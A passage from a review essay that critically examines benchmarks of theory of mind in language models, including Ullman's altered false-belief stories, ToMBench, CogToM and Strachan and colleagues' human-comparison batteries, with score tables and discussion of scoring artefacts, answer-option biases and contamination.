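The older model did better than GPT-4 on the three lower rows. If models failed these only because they lacked knowledge, the more capable model should have failed less often. GPT-4 seems instead to have learned more strongly that the character goes back to where the object was, and to have applied this where it no longer held. Pang and colleagues later proposed that inferring a false belief despite a transparent container would indicate explicit training on such tests. But ordinary exposure to many Sally-Anne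 stories could produce the same error, and nobody outside OpenAI can check which was the cause.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two other causes. People seldom write down the obvious, so training data would contain few stories in which someone looks for an object and finds it where it plainly is. Companies also train chat models to be helpful, which may lead a model to treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label that Sam cannot read.

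ChatGPT made a similar error on a true-belief control. Natalie and Michal are in a room. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. When Natalie left before the move, ChatGPT correctly answered that she would look in box A. It gave the same answer in the control, where she never left, and explained that she "did not witness" the move.

Shapira and colleagues also compared Kosinski's transfer tasks with 30 stories from ToMi, rewriting the ToMi questions as sentences to complete to match Kosinski's format. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's tasks but 52% on the ToMi stories without second-order questions and 20% with them. Davinci-003 also scored 87% on Kosinski's tasks, but 21% on ToMi without second-order questions and 10% with them. The researchers conclude that the models had been recognising the Sally-Anne pattern in Kosinski's stories.

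Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because davinci-003's 21% is a joint score over four questions per story. Scored by question type, it correctly answered 100% of the reality questions, 97% of the memory questions and 62% of the first-order belief questions. But 62% is poor when there are only two containers to choose from. Some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguities in ToMi's stories.

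The wider study covered 15 models and six sets of social-reasoning questions, and no model did well on all six. On a set about moving triangles and circles that behave like people, the best score was 96%. On a set about faux pas, in which someone unintentionally says something hurtful or embarrassing, GPT-4 answered 74% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 27% of the stories. Always giving the most common answer would have got 55% of the questions right, and every question right in 30% of the stories, slightly more than GPT-4 managed.

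Shapira and colleagues hold that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general, a standard many adults would also fail to meet.

### What else an altered story tests

Kosinski also replies to Ullman that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. Similarly, children from poor families once did badly on an intelligence-test question because they didn't know what a regatta was. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, agree that altered stories also test physical knowledge, memory and reading, because they are usually longer and more complicated than the originals. Developmental psychologists have had the same argument about children, and some found signs of theory of mind at younger ages after making the tasks easier in other respects.

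Hu and colleagues add that putting a scene into words changes it. A child watching a puppet show can see that the bag is transparent and ignore the label, but a reader may reasonably infer that the label matters because the writer chose to mention it. People also did worse on altered stories in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), although models did much worse than people. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing people on the same items and adding controls for each extra demand in an item.

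This reply fits the transparent containers and the cat on the box, which both depend on picturing a scene, but it hardly applies to the story in which Sam wrote the label herself or to the question about Mark. Shapira and colleagues concede that recognizing that someone can see through plastic requires some knowledge of physics, but they point to the ToMi stories as a purer test that models also failed.

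Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues tested the reply directly in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025). They started from 14 stories in which a woman finds a transparent container with a misleading label. In one, she is delighted to find a container full of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model must choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They then reworded the stories, and each new wording supplied one step of reasoning the model might have been missing. Each model answered every version 20 times.

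| Wording | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A transparent container | 22% | 20% |
| A see-through container | 19% | 20% |
| A transparent container that anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
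| Control: she reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |
| Control: she reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so Kosinski's suggestion is probably not the main reason for these failures. Adding that the character looks at the container helped somewhat, but GPT-4 still chose the label more than half the time. GPT-4 reached 90% only when the story also said she recognised the contents, which is about the same as its score on Kosinski's ordinary contents tasks.

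The two controls address other explanations for that jump. One is that the longer wording puts more text between the label and the question, which might weaken the label's influence on the answer. "Recognises what it says" adds about the same amount of text, and GPT-4 scored only 27%. This control isn't quite neutral because it draws attention back to the label, which may be why GPT-4 scored lower on it than on the version in which she simply looks. The other explanation is that any mention of her mental state would prompt the model to reason about it. "Visualises what is inside" mentions a mental state as well as the contents, and GPT-4 scored 56%.

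However, people can visualise something that isn't there. Someone who has just read "jam" might visualise jam, so an answer near 50% is defensible. People can only recognise what is in front of them. GPT-4's answers followed this difference between two similar verbs, which would be surprising if it had been matching the story to a memorised template.

The results therefore show that GPT-4 does not always name whatever is on the label. Pi and colleagues also note that their successful wording is no closer to Kosinski's originals than the failed ones are, so similarity to training examples is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the sentence that helped gives away most of the answer. Once a reader knows that the woman has recognised the ice cream, the reader only has to connect it with her delight. GPT-4 had failed at the earlier step of inferring what a person knows from what that person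 looks at.

That step is arguably part of theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge, and Ullman cites evidence that young children can take it. So the extra demand that GPT-4 could not meet seems to fall within the ability the test was supposed to measure. The study also covers only one of the eight alterations and two models from 2023. It doesn't explain the failure on the question about Mark, which doesn't require anyone to see through anything.

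### Whether the failures lasted

Ullman expected later models to pass his stories but thought this would prove little, because companies can train new versions on the published failures, a practice Hu and colleagues call "training away". In a footnote, he apologises to future researchers for probably having spoiled the examples. He also declined to publish a program for generating more, because a model could learn to handle everything the program produced and still have no general method.

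Shapira and colleagues argue that nobody can verify that theory of mind emerged in a model whose training data is secret. But exposure to test items doesn't guarantee a high score. OpenAI acknowledged that some test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of benchmarks, had got into GPT-4's training data. One of the six test sets that Shapira and colleagues used comes from BIG-bench. It asks, for example, whether "John knows that Ann thinks there is milk in the kitchen" implies that Ann thinks so. GPT-4 scored 43%, well below the 63% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

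*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models still fail the altered stories. The researchers wrote two new stories for each of seven of Ullman's eight changes, leaving out the question about Mark, and gave them to models released by 2025. A model received one point for a right answer with sound reasoning, and half a point if it came close or corrected itself when asked why.

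| Model | Mislabelled container (8 stories) | Phone call about the move (2) | Transparent containers in a transfer story (2) | On, not in (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with thinking | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, without thinking | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the alterations no longer make these models fail. The stories were new, so the models had not simply memorised Ullman's wording, but they could have learned the general form of his changes from the debate about them. That would not easily explain why the models still almost always failed on the two changes where GPT-4 scored 0% in 2023, since critics had been publishing those two for just as long as the others.

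The table also weakens the argument about transparency. All four reasoning models earned full marks on at least one of the two stories about a mislabelled transparent container, and three did so on both. So they can infer that a person sees through a transparent container, at least when a misleading label is the only obstacle. But when someone moves an object between transparent containers while its owner is away, the same models predict that the owner will look in the old place.

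De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they cannot picture the scene. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. Anyone who imagines Adu walking back in will probably imagine him seeing it. But a summary of Claude's reasoning describes the story as "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. An over-learned pattern would explain this at least as well as a lack of visual imagination, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The story may also share the ambiguity of Ullman's originals, because Adu might go to the chest out of habit before noticing the flower on the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues did not test how people answer the same questions.

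Thinking before answering clearly helped Claude with the mislabelled containers. De Haan and colleagues suggest that thinking makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of reasoning. They describe a story in which Jake fills a shoebox with toys and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without thinking first, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. Asked why, it changed its answer and correctly explained that he had packed the toys. However, its second answer began "You're right to question this!", so Claude may have taken the question as a sign that it was wrong and switched to the only other candidate answer.

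Nobody appears to have published results for models released in 2026 on Ullman's altered stories. Those models do much better on nested beliefs in Hi-ToM, but Hi-ToM's stories have no transparent containers, and their characters never come back to find an object in plain view.

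## ToMBench: eight tasks and 31 abilities in multiple choice

The Sally-Anne stories, Hi-ToM and Ullman's alterations all test beliefs, nearly always about where an object is or what a container holds. Theory of mind also covers emotions, desires, intentions and what people mean when they hint or joke, and a model could be good at some of these and poor at others. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *ToMBench* to cover as much of this range as written text allows, with 2,860 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English.

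### Building the suite

ToMBench takes its abilities from a psychology framework called Abilities in Theory of Mind Space, or ATOMS. Cindy Beaudoin and colleagues developed it in 2020 by reviewing theory-of-mind tests used with young children and sorting the abilities they test. ATOMS has 39 abilities in seven groups. Chen and colleagues left out some mixed abilities and the whole perception group, which requires pictures. The remaining 31 fall into six groups: emotion, desire, intention, knowledge, belief and non-literal communication. One of the emotion abilities is understanding that people may hide what they feel.

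The question formats come from eight established psychological tests:

| Task | What the answerer must do | Stories | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected outcome | Explain an emotion that doesn't fit the situation | 100 | 300 |
| Scalar implicature | Estimate a quantity from what a partly informed speaker says | 100 | 200 |
| Persuasion | Choose how one character could persuade another | 100 | 100 |
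| False belief | Track beliefs about a moved object or a mislabelled container | 100 | 600 |
| Ambiguous story | Interpret a social scene in which the motives are unclear | 100 | 200 |
| Hinting | Say what a character means by an indirect remark | 93 | 103 |
| Strange stories | Recognise and explain lies, irony, jokes and pretence | 201 | 407 |
| Faux pas | Notice when someone unintentionally says something hurtful | 140 | 560 |

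These 2,470 questions cover only 19 of the 31 abilities, so Chen and colleagues wrote another 390 for the other 12.

The researchers wrote all the items themselves, in Chinese, after training from psychologists. They took plot ideas from posts on sites such as Reddit and Weibo. One researcher then answered the items another had written, and the two discussed any disagreements. In a second round, a third researcher helped settle those that remained. The reported final agreement of 99.4% was measured after these discussions, so it doesn't show how often two people would choose the same answer independently. GPT-4 translated the items into English without being given the right answers, and the researchers checked the translations.

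ToMBench uses newly written items to avoid contamination. In a check described in its appendix, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each asked for an example of the Sally-Anne test, and both produced almost the original story, including the marble, the basket and the box. The models had clearly learned about the test in training, but the check doesn't measure how much this raised their scores on older benchmarks.

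In one item, slightly reworded, a boy called Xiao Ming gets a bicycle for his birthday. He should be very happy but is very disappointed, and the model has to choose the reason.

- A. He worries that cycling will affect his schoolwork.
- B. He is afraid that his classmates will laugh at him for cycling to school.
- C. He thinks the colour doesn't go with his clothes.
- D. He was hoping for a computer.

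The intended answer is evidently D, because another question about the same story mentions that Xiao Ming had hoped for a computer or a new game. Nothing in the story favours D, so the reader has to guess which reason is most common among disappointed children. ToMBench classes this as a false-belief question. The false belief is presumably Xiao Ming's expectation of a computer, which the reader learns about only from option D. On the 100 questions of this kind, people chose the official answer 81% of the time.

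### The first results

Chen and colleagues tested 20 graduate students and ten models from 2023. The students averaged 85.4% over the eight tasks. The best model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, averaged 75.3% in Chinese and 74.0% in English. GPT-3.5 averaged about 60%, and several smaller models averaged below 50%.

GPT-4 scored 90.8% on the false-belief task, and the students scored 86.8%. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lead to the many false-belief stories in circulation and to the fixed plots of their own stories, which help a model trained on similar ones. The lead came mostly from second-order questions, where GPT-4 scored 97.5% and the students 81%. On questions about the contents of containers, GPT-4 scored 75% and the students 82.5%.

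Its lowest score, 48%, was on scalar implicature. In one story, almost every letter that Laura's company receives contains a cheque. Five letters arrive, and Laura says she has looked at three and found cheques in two. The reader must estimate how many of the five contain cheques, and the official answer is four. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this task involves mathematical reasoning, which the models of the time were bad at. A low score may therefore have little to do with understanding what Laura knows.

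Prompting the models to reason step by step did not raise their scores on average. The November version of GPT-4 went from 74.0% to 74.1% in English, and the November version of GPT-3.5 fell from 59.7% to 56.4% in Chinese. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model without a robust theory of mind will break a problem into steps that don't match how people reason about it. On questions about what characters know, however, the mean score of the ten models rose from about 34% to 41% in both languages.

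The exception includes the 30 questions about pretend play, on which GPT-4 did worst. In one, a robot called Tara lives in an undersea city with no flying creatures and has never understood what they are. She swings her arms up and down, like a bird flapping its wings. The model must say what she is probably imitating: a fish moving its fins, a soaring eagle, a butterfly or a bat. The answer is the fish, because Tara can't imitate something she doesn't know about. People got 93.3% of these questions right. In English, the November version of GPT-4 got 26.7% right, and the June 2023 version got 3.3%, or one question out of 30. Guessing would give 25%, so something led the June version to the wrong options, most likely the resemblance to a bird.

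The figures that Chen and colleagues highlight exaggerate the gap. The students answered in Chinese, in which the June version scored 40%. Step-by-step prompting raised the English scores to 46.7% for the November version and 23.3% for the June version. With the same prompting in Chinese, the November version reached 66.7%. That is still well below 93.3%, but because the scores improve so much with a different prompt or language, the low ones are not simply due to a failure to learn that people can't imitate what they don't know.

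### Scores since 2024

Gong and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on ToMBench and on *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025), a newer set of questions about conversations. *ToMATO* used a language model to play both characters in each conversation. Each character wrote down a private thought before speaking, and the questions are about what a character was thinking or feeling at a particular moment.

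| Model | ToMBench | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.7% | 82.2% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 80.3% | 79.2% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 80.1% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 77.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 72.9% | 64.8% |

The best of these ToMBench scores is within four points of the students' 85.4%, but the improvement since 2023 may be smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues gave each of the eight tasks equal weight. If every question counts equally instead, the false-belief task makes up almost a quarter of the total. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 then scores 78.5% rather than 75.3%, while the students' score hardly changes. If Gong and colleagues counted every question equally, o3 scored only about three points higher than GPT-4 had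 two years earlier.

Reasoning models beat the ordinary models from the same family in every case on ToMBench, but lost to them in every case on ToMATO. A researcher who had used only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that long reasoning helps or harms theory of mind, depending on which one they used.

Published scores for 2026 cover small, cheap models on part of the suite. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used 730 of the English questions, on which GPT-5.6-Luna scored 73.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 70.0%. These scores are not evidence of a decline. GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% on the same 730 questions, whereas Chen and colleagues had measured the same dated version at 59.5% on the eight tasks in English. Presumably the selected questions are easier or the scoring was more generous. Jev, a model designed to pick from a list of options rather than write text, scored highest,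 at 76.7%.

### Scoring whole stories

Most stories in ToMBench come with several questions. Chen and colleagues also applied joint scoring, which treats all the questions about a story as one set. They borrowed the idea from FANToM, a benchmark of conversations. The table compares the students with the November version of GPT-4 in Chinese.

| Task | People, by question | GPT-4, by question | People, by story | GPT-4, by story |
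|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected outcome | 89.3% | 76.7% | 74.0% | 45.0% |
| Scalar implicature | 75.5% | 48.0% | 58.0% | 20.0% |
| Persuasion | 70.0% | 61.0% | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| False belief | 86.8% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Ambiguous story | 95.0% | 83.0% | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Hinting | 97.1% | 88.3% | 96.8% | 87.1% |
| Strange stories | 89.2% | 76.2% | 79.6% | 57.2% |
| Faux pas | 80.4% | 78.6% | 47.1% | 46.4% |
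| Average | 85.4% | 75.3% | 71.8% | 55.6% |

The average gap grew from 10.1 to 16.2 points. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that models do not fully understand social situations the way people do.

As with Kosinski's 16-answer tasks, however, much of the drop comes from requiring every answer to be correct. Someone who answers 85% of questions correctly, with independent errors, would get all six questions about a story right only 38% of the time (0.85⁶). A drop of that size therefore does not by itself show that the answerer used a shortcut.

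The same arithmetic usually widens the gap between two high scores. On the ambiguous stories, which have two questions each, people scored 95% and GPT-4 scored 83%, a gap of 12 points. Squaring those figures gives 90% and 69%, the story scores that Chen and colleagues measured, and the gap becomes 21 points. If errors had been independent on every task, the average gap would have grown to about 14 points even if people and GPT-4 did not differ in how they understand a story as a whole.

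It is more informative to compare each story score with the score that independent errors would produce. The false-belief task, with six questions per story, gives the clearest differences:

| False-belief task | By question | By story, if errors were independent | By story, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.8% | 43% | 59% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 90.8% | 56% | 59% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 86.3% | 41% | 27% |

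The students answered every question about a story correctly more often than they would have if their errors were independent, so their mistakes must have clustered in the same stories. This would happen if a student lost track of a story and then got several questions about it wrong. The June version of GPT-4 answered almost as many questions correctly as the students did, but its errors were spread across far more stories.

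The breakdown by ability helps explain this. Half of the 100 stories involve a moved object and half a mislabelled container. The June version failed 73 stories, with no errors on location questions, 58 on contents questions and 24 on second-order questions. The second-order errors can account for at most 24 failures among the object stories, so it must have failed at least 49 of the 50 container stories, in most cases because of a single wrong answer.

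GPT-4 probably kept getting the same kind of question wrong. The cause could be a real gap in its reasoning or a fault in the question, and people also found the container stories harder. The pattern can't be guessed from the 86.3% or the 27%, but a researcher could settle the matter quickly by reading the 58 wrong answers.

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) used another way to check whether models that answer correctly have also tracked the characters' beliefs. They asked models to write out what each character believes in 895 ToMBench stories, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In their example, Bob leaves the room before Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but misidentify where Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is.

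The best model scored 61.6% on a measure that combines the share of expected beliefs it listed with the share of its listed beliefs that were expected. Models did much better, up to 86%, when they were given the beliefs and only had to label them, for example as true or false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the lists of expected beliefs, and GPT-5 judged the matches. The researchers had first compared Claude's work with human lists for 21 other stories. A low score could mean that a model had missed a belief, or that it had listed a reasonable one that Claude had left out.

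### What 20 students can establish

The human score of 85.4% comes from 20 graduate students who completed the Chinese version "together". This suggests they split the questions, about 143 each, and that each question had only one human answer. If so, nobody can tell the questions people find hard from those with a doubtful official answer.

The persuasion task probably has many items with doubtful answers. In one story, six-year-old Xiao Hong wants to go to the amusement park, but her father says it is too noisy. She could look up what parks do to reduce noise, tell him how much she wants to go, suggest a zoo instead, or propose going early in the morning. Any of these might work on a real father. The students agreed with the official answers on this task only 70% of the time, and even the researchers reached 95% after discussing every item. A model that scored 90% would have learned to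 agree with the people who wrote the test, but it would not necessarily be better than people at persuasion.

These doubtful items can help detect contamination. The questions have been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on them, and Chung and colleagues say they cannot exclude this. A model that had memorised the answers would do well even where the official answer is close to arbitrary. If a model's score on persuasion rose far above 70% while its scores on clearer tasks hardly moved, memorisation would be a likely explanation. Overall scores of around 80% in 2025 suggest that the models had not memorised the whole suite, but they could have seen parts of it.

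Some abilities have only 20 questions, which Chen and colleagues list among the suite's limitations. A model with a true success rate of 70% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 questions. On emotion regulation, people scored 70% and the November version of GPT-4 scored 55%, a difference of three questions. On questions about people with different desires, the June version scored 70% in Chinese and 40% in English on the same 20 items. GPT-4 beat the students on nine of the 31 abilities, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the small samples. Small samples may also partly explain its deficits on other abilities.

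Chen and colleagues also tried to find out how a model reaches its answers. They examined one pretend-play story, about a robot on a space station without plants, that ChatGLM3 got wrong. ChatGLM3 is an openly available model with six billion parameters. They compared the ten words to which the model gave most attention with ten words that a student chose. Attention is the internal weighting that determines how much each word influences the processing of the others. They concluded from the model's words that language models rely on associations between meanings, in this case between swaying movements and flowers.

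This account of the error is plausible and would also explain the 3.3%. But it rests on one story and one small model that scored below 50% on the suite, and a word can receive a lot of attention without determining the answer. The student's report of which words seemed important is also a different kind of evidence from a measurement inside a network.

### Clues in the answer options

Multiple choice makes scoring quick and consistent, but it also gives a model extra cues to the answer. Chen and colleagues note that the high scores on the faux pas task come partly from its yes/no questions. The strange stories have the same problem. Half of the questions in the printed examples ask whether what a character says is true. Because the stories are about lies, irony, jokes and pretence, the answer is "no" in seven of the eight examples. A program that always answered "no" would do well on these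 questions without reading the stories.

Shinoda and colleagues looked for subtler clues by counting words. In questions with four options, a word unrelated to correctness should appear in the correct option about a quarter of the time. They marked a word as biased if it appeared there more or less often than that by a margin that chance would exceed about 5% of the time. They then calculated the share of distinct words in the options that were biased.

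| Benchmark | Share of words that are biased |
|---|---|
| ToMATO | 1.16% |
| Social-IQa (everyday social situations) | 3.34% |
| FANToM | 4.49% |
| ToMBench | 6.04% |

ToMBench has the largest share of the four, probably because its wrong options had to be invented. Wrong answers that people make up tend to differ from right ones in some way, for instance by being shorter. ToMATO's wrong options are instead thoughts that the same character had at other points in the conversation.

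But ToMBench's 6% is less damaging than it may seem, because some of it must be due to chance. With a 5% threshold, about one common word in twenty will be marked by luck alone, and fewer of the rare ones, since a word that occurs only once can't reach the threshold. The count also doesn't show how many questions a model could answer by using the biased words. Shinoda and colleagues did test one word-based rule on ToMATO. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the question scored 36.8%, compared with 25% for guessing and 87.3% for people. A direct test for ToMBench would be to remove the stories and see how many questions a model still gets right from the options.

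Answer options may lower a model's score as well as raise it. When Gong and colleagues removed the options from Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen reasoning model did much better. Their written reasoning showed that, when given options, they looked for the one that best matched the story instead of working out the answer first.

### CogToM's 46 tasks

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader suite built on the same principle. It has 8,513 items in Chinese and English, covering 46 types of task, most adapted from psychology and four new. It includes perception, which Chen and colleagues left out, by describing a scene in words and asking what it looks like from another person's position. Tong and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in different orders, so that a preference for option A, for example, would not affect the result.

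Of the 22 models tested, Llama 2 models from 2023 got between 45% and 55% right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, from late 2025, got more than 80%. On task types from earlier benchmarks, the average scores for individual questions clustered between 90% and 100%, even with the weaker models included. The new types were harder. For example, the models averaged about 95% on stories about a person with several desires, but about 60% on the yummy-yucky task, which tests understanding that other people may like different food.

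Perception was by far the hardest category, with a median score of about 20%, slightly below chance. Tong and colleagues conclude that models are good at interpreting emotions and figures of speech but bad at working out what someone else can see. They compare this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for small children are often hard for machines.

The difficulty may not be with other minds, though. To describe a table from the opposite side, a model must swap left and right and work out which objects block which. It might fail just as badly if asked what a camera would record from there. Scores below chance also suggest a consistent mistake, perhaps describing the scene from the viewpoint the model was given instead of the other person's.

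For this study, people wrote five to ten examples for each task, GPT-5.1 expanded them to as many as 150, and human annotators answered the resulting questions. If their answer differed from GPT-5.1's, the researchers revised or dropped the item. This would tend to remove questions that GPT-5.1, one of the models they tested, gets wrong. The advantage can't have been decisive, since Qwen3-235B did about as well, but the suite may be easier for all models than one written entirely by people. On the 2,154 English items that Chung and colleagues used, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 81.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 77.7%, while Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller model, scored 65.1%.

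### The argument over breadth

The best argument for broad suites is that they have found weaknesses that narrower tests would miss. Someone who had tested only false beliefs in 2023 would have concluded that GPT-4 was slightly better than graduate students. ToMBench showed that the same model was far behind them on pretend play, and CogToM found its lowest scores in the one group of abilities that ToMBench had left out. Breadth also matters to anyone deploying a model, because an assistant might keep track of who knows about a surprise party but not notice when a guest is hiding disappointment.

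Hu and colleagues think that this approach can make only limited progress. They compare it to cataloguing multiplication problems instead of studying the method, since any catalogue will leave out most problems. They mention ATOMS as an attempt to go beyond false beliefs by listing more behaviours. The growth from eight tasks to 46 in two years fits their description. Tong and colleagues wanted to cover more of what psychologists test. Their results suggest that the best current models have nearly mastered the older tasks, and models will presumably master the new ones too.

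Some researchers would rather start from a theory of the computation and derive a small number of tests from it. One such theory is that people infer others' beliefs and desires from their actions by assuming that they act sensibly. AGENT, a benchmark from 2021, applies this to animated scenes. A system might learn from scenes in which a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit instead of walking around it, and then be tested on a scene with a hole in a barrier. The same principle applies, but a system that has learned only about bridges will fail. BigToM, from 2023, uses a language model to write stories from a diagram of how what people see affects what they believe, and how their beliefs affect what they do. This lets researchers change one link at a time.

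This is a better way to find out whether a model has learned a general method, but it depends on choosing the right theory. Hu and colleagues don't say whether people actually reason backwards from actions. Such a theory also might not lead anyone to test for white lies or faux pas, which depend on social conventions as well as on beliefs and desires. A catalogue compiled from decades of work with children is more likely to include something that a particular theory leaves out.

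A failure in a broad suite can reveal a weakness that nobody was looking for, but a pass is much weaker evidence. With only 20 or 30 questions of one kind and no matched controls, a model can get them right in many ways. In the question about Tara, three of the four options are flying creatures, so a model could find the answer by picking the odd one out.

Adding controls would fix this and keep the catalogue. In a second version of the story, Tara could have watched films about eagles, which would make the eagle the natural answer. A program that picks the odd one out would fail this version, and a model that relies on the resemblance to a bird would fail the original. But controls for all 31 abilities would at least double the number of items, and Chen and colleagues found it impractical to write more than 20 questions for some abilities.

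## Psychological test batteries given to both people and models

ToMBench's human score came from only 20 students. Psychologists usually collect dozens of answers to every item, and they have used some tests long enough to know what mistakes people make on them. Several studies have applied these methods by giving language models and larger samples of people the same stories or games.

### Five tests and three models

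In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, James Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an openly available model from Meta. They ran each of five tests 15 times on each model, starting a new chat each time, and gave each test to about 50 people. The main battery involved 250 people, and follow-up experiments brought the total to 1,907.

Because four of the tests had been published and the models could have seen them in training, the researchers wrote new items with the same logic but different details: three false-belief stories, five faux pas, six hints and four strange stories. The fifth test, on irony, was not publicly available. The table compares each model's performance with people's on the original items.

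| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Equal, near perfect | Equal, near perfect | Equal, near perfect |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Much worse, near zero | Better |

The false-belief result is weak evidence of mental-state reasoning, because a program that always names the place where the character left the object would get every item right. The test's true-belief controls don't rule out this strategy, because in them the second character moves a different object and the first character's object stays where it was.

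GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones. The only significant drop was GPT-3.5's on faux pas, where its score was already close to zero. Strachan and colleagues consider this a convincing check for hinting and strange stories, which require a written explanation, but a limited one for false belief and faux pas, whose regular structure allows shortcuts. The new items also always came last in the chat, so practice on earlier items may have hidden a drop. GPT-3.5 made fewer mistakes on irony as a chat went on.

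### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get some new ones. Four questions follow each story, and Strachan and colleagues scored only the last, which here is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer to that question is "no" in every story.

GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but it often replied that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. That answer is literally true but counted as wrong. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know.

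The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to infer that Lisa didn't know. It might have considered both possibilities without rating either as more likely. Or it might have reached the right conclusion but not stated it, perhaps because OpenAI trains its models not to make claims that lack support. To test these explanations, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered every question correctly in this form. GPT-3.5 also improved, although it missed the faux pas in about 9% of items.

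But "didn't know" was also the right answer to every reworded question, so a bias towards that answer could have produced GPT-4's perfect score, as well as LLaMA2's near-perfect score on the original test. So the researchers wrote six stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael, a lonely boy who wrote poetry at school, has become a confident adult. At a reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. In the faux pas ending, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes that boy isn't there. In the neutral ending, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether Michael still writes poetry, so she evidently knows who he is.

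In a new sample of 900 people, each person answered questions about one story. Like these people, GPT-4 chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas ending than for the neutral one, and "knew" more often for the ending about his poetry. But it committed to an answer less often than people did. For the neutral ending, it answered that it couldn't tell in 42 of 90 responses, compared with 28 of 303 for people. LLaMA2's answers did not differ significantly between the neutral ending and the one in which Amanda recognises Michael.

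The models also had to say whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| | Faux pas | Neutral | Speaker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LLaMA2 reported an offensive remark even when Amanda only asked for directions to the bar. The original test had therefore ranked the models in the wrong order. LLaMA2 scored higher than people because its bias happened to match the answer key, and GPT-4 scored low because it declined to guess.

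Strachan and colleagues call LLaMA2's superiority illusory. That seems right, although a bias toward answering "didn't know" can't alone explain the model's answers, because it gave that answer more often after a faux pas than after a neutral remark. GPT-4's low score is still informative. People work out what others know so that they can decide what to do, and an assistant that infers Lisa's ignorance only when asked what is more likely might handle the conversation badly. But the problem would then be its reluctance to commit, and more practice at inferring beliefs might not help.

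### EPITOME: what the speaker knows

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) compared models with people on EPITOME, a battery of six experiments. These cover false beliefs, nested mental states, the feelings and motives of characters in a short story, strange stories, indirect requests and scalar implicature. Models matched people on several experiments but made systematic errors on others, especially where they had to use what a speaker knows to interpret what the speaker means.

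Indirect requests, for example, require the answerer to combine the speaker's words with what the speaker knows, as does ToMBench's question about how many of Laura's letters contain cheques. Someone who remarks that a room is cold may be asking for the heating to be turned on, but if they already know that the heater is broken, the remark is more likely to be a complaint.

GPT-4's high score on hinting does not necessarily contradict this. Every story in the hinting test ends with a hint, so a model that treats any remark as a hint has an advantage, much as LLaMA2 did on faux pas. In EPITOME, the remark is a request in only some items, which removes that advantage. Differences in models and scoring could also explain part of the gap.

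Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, calculate that the best model averaged 58.9% on EPITOME and people averaged 70.6%. Without the human figure, a reader might compare the models with 100%.

### Nested beliefs and 29,259 answers

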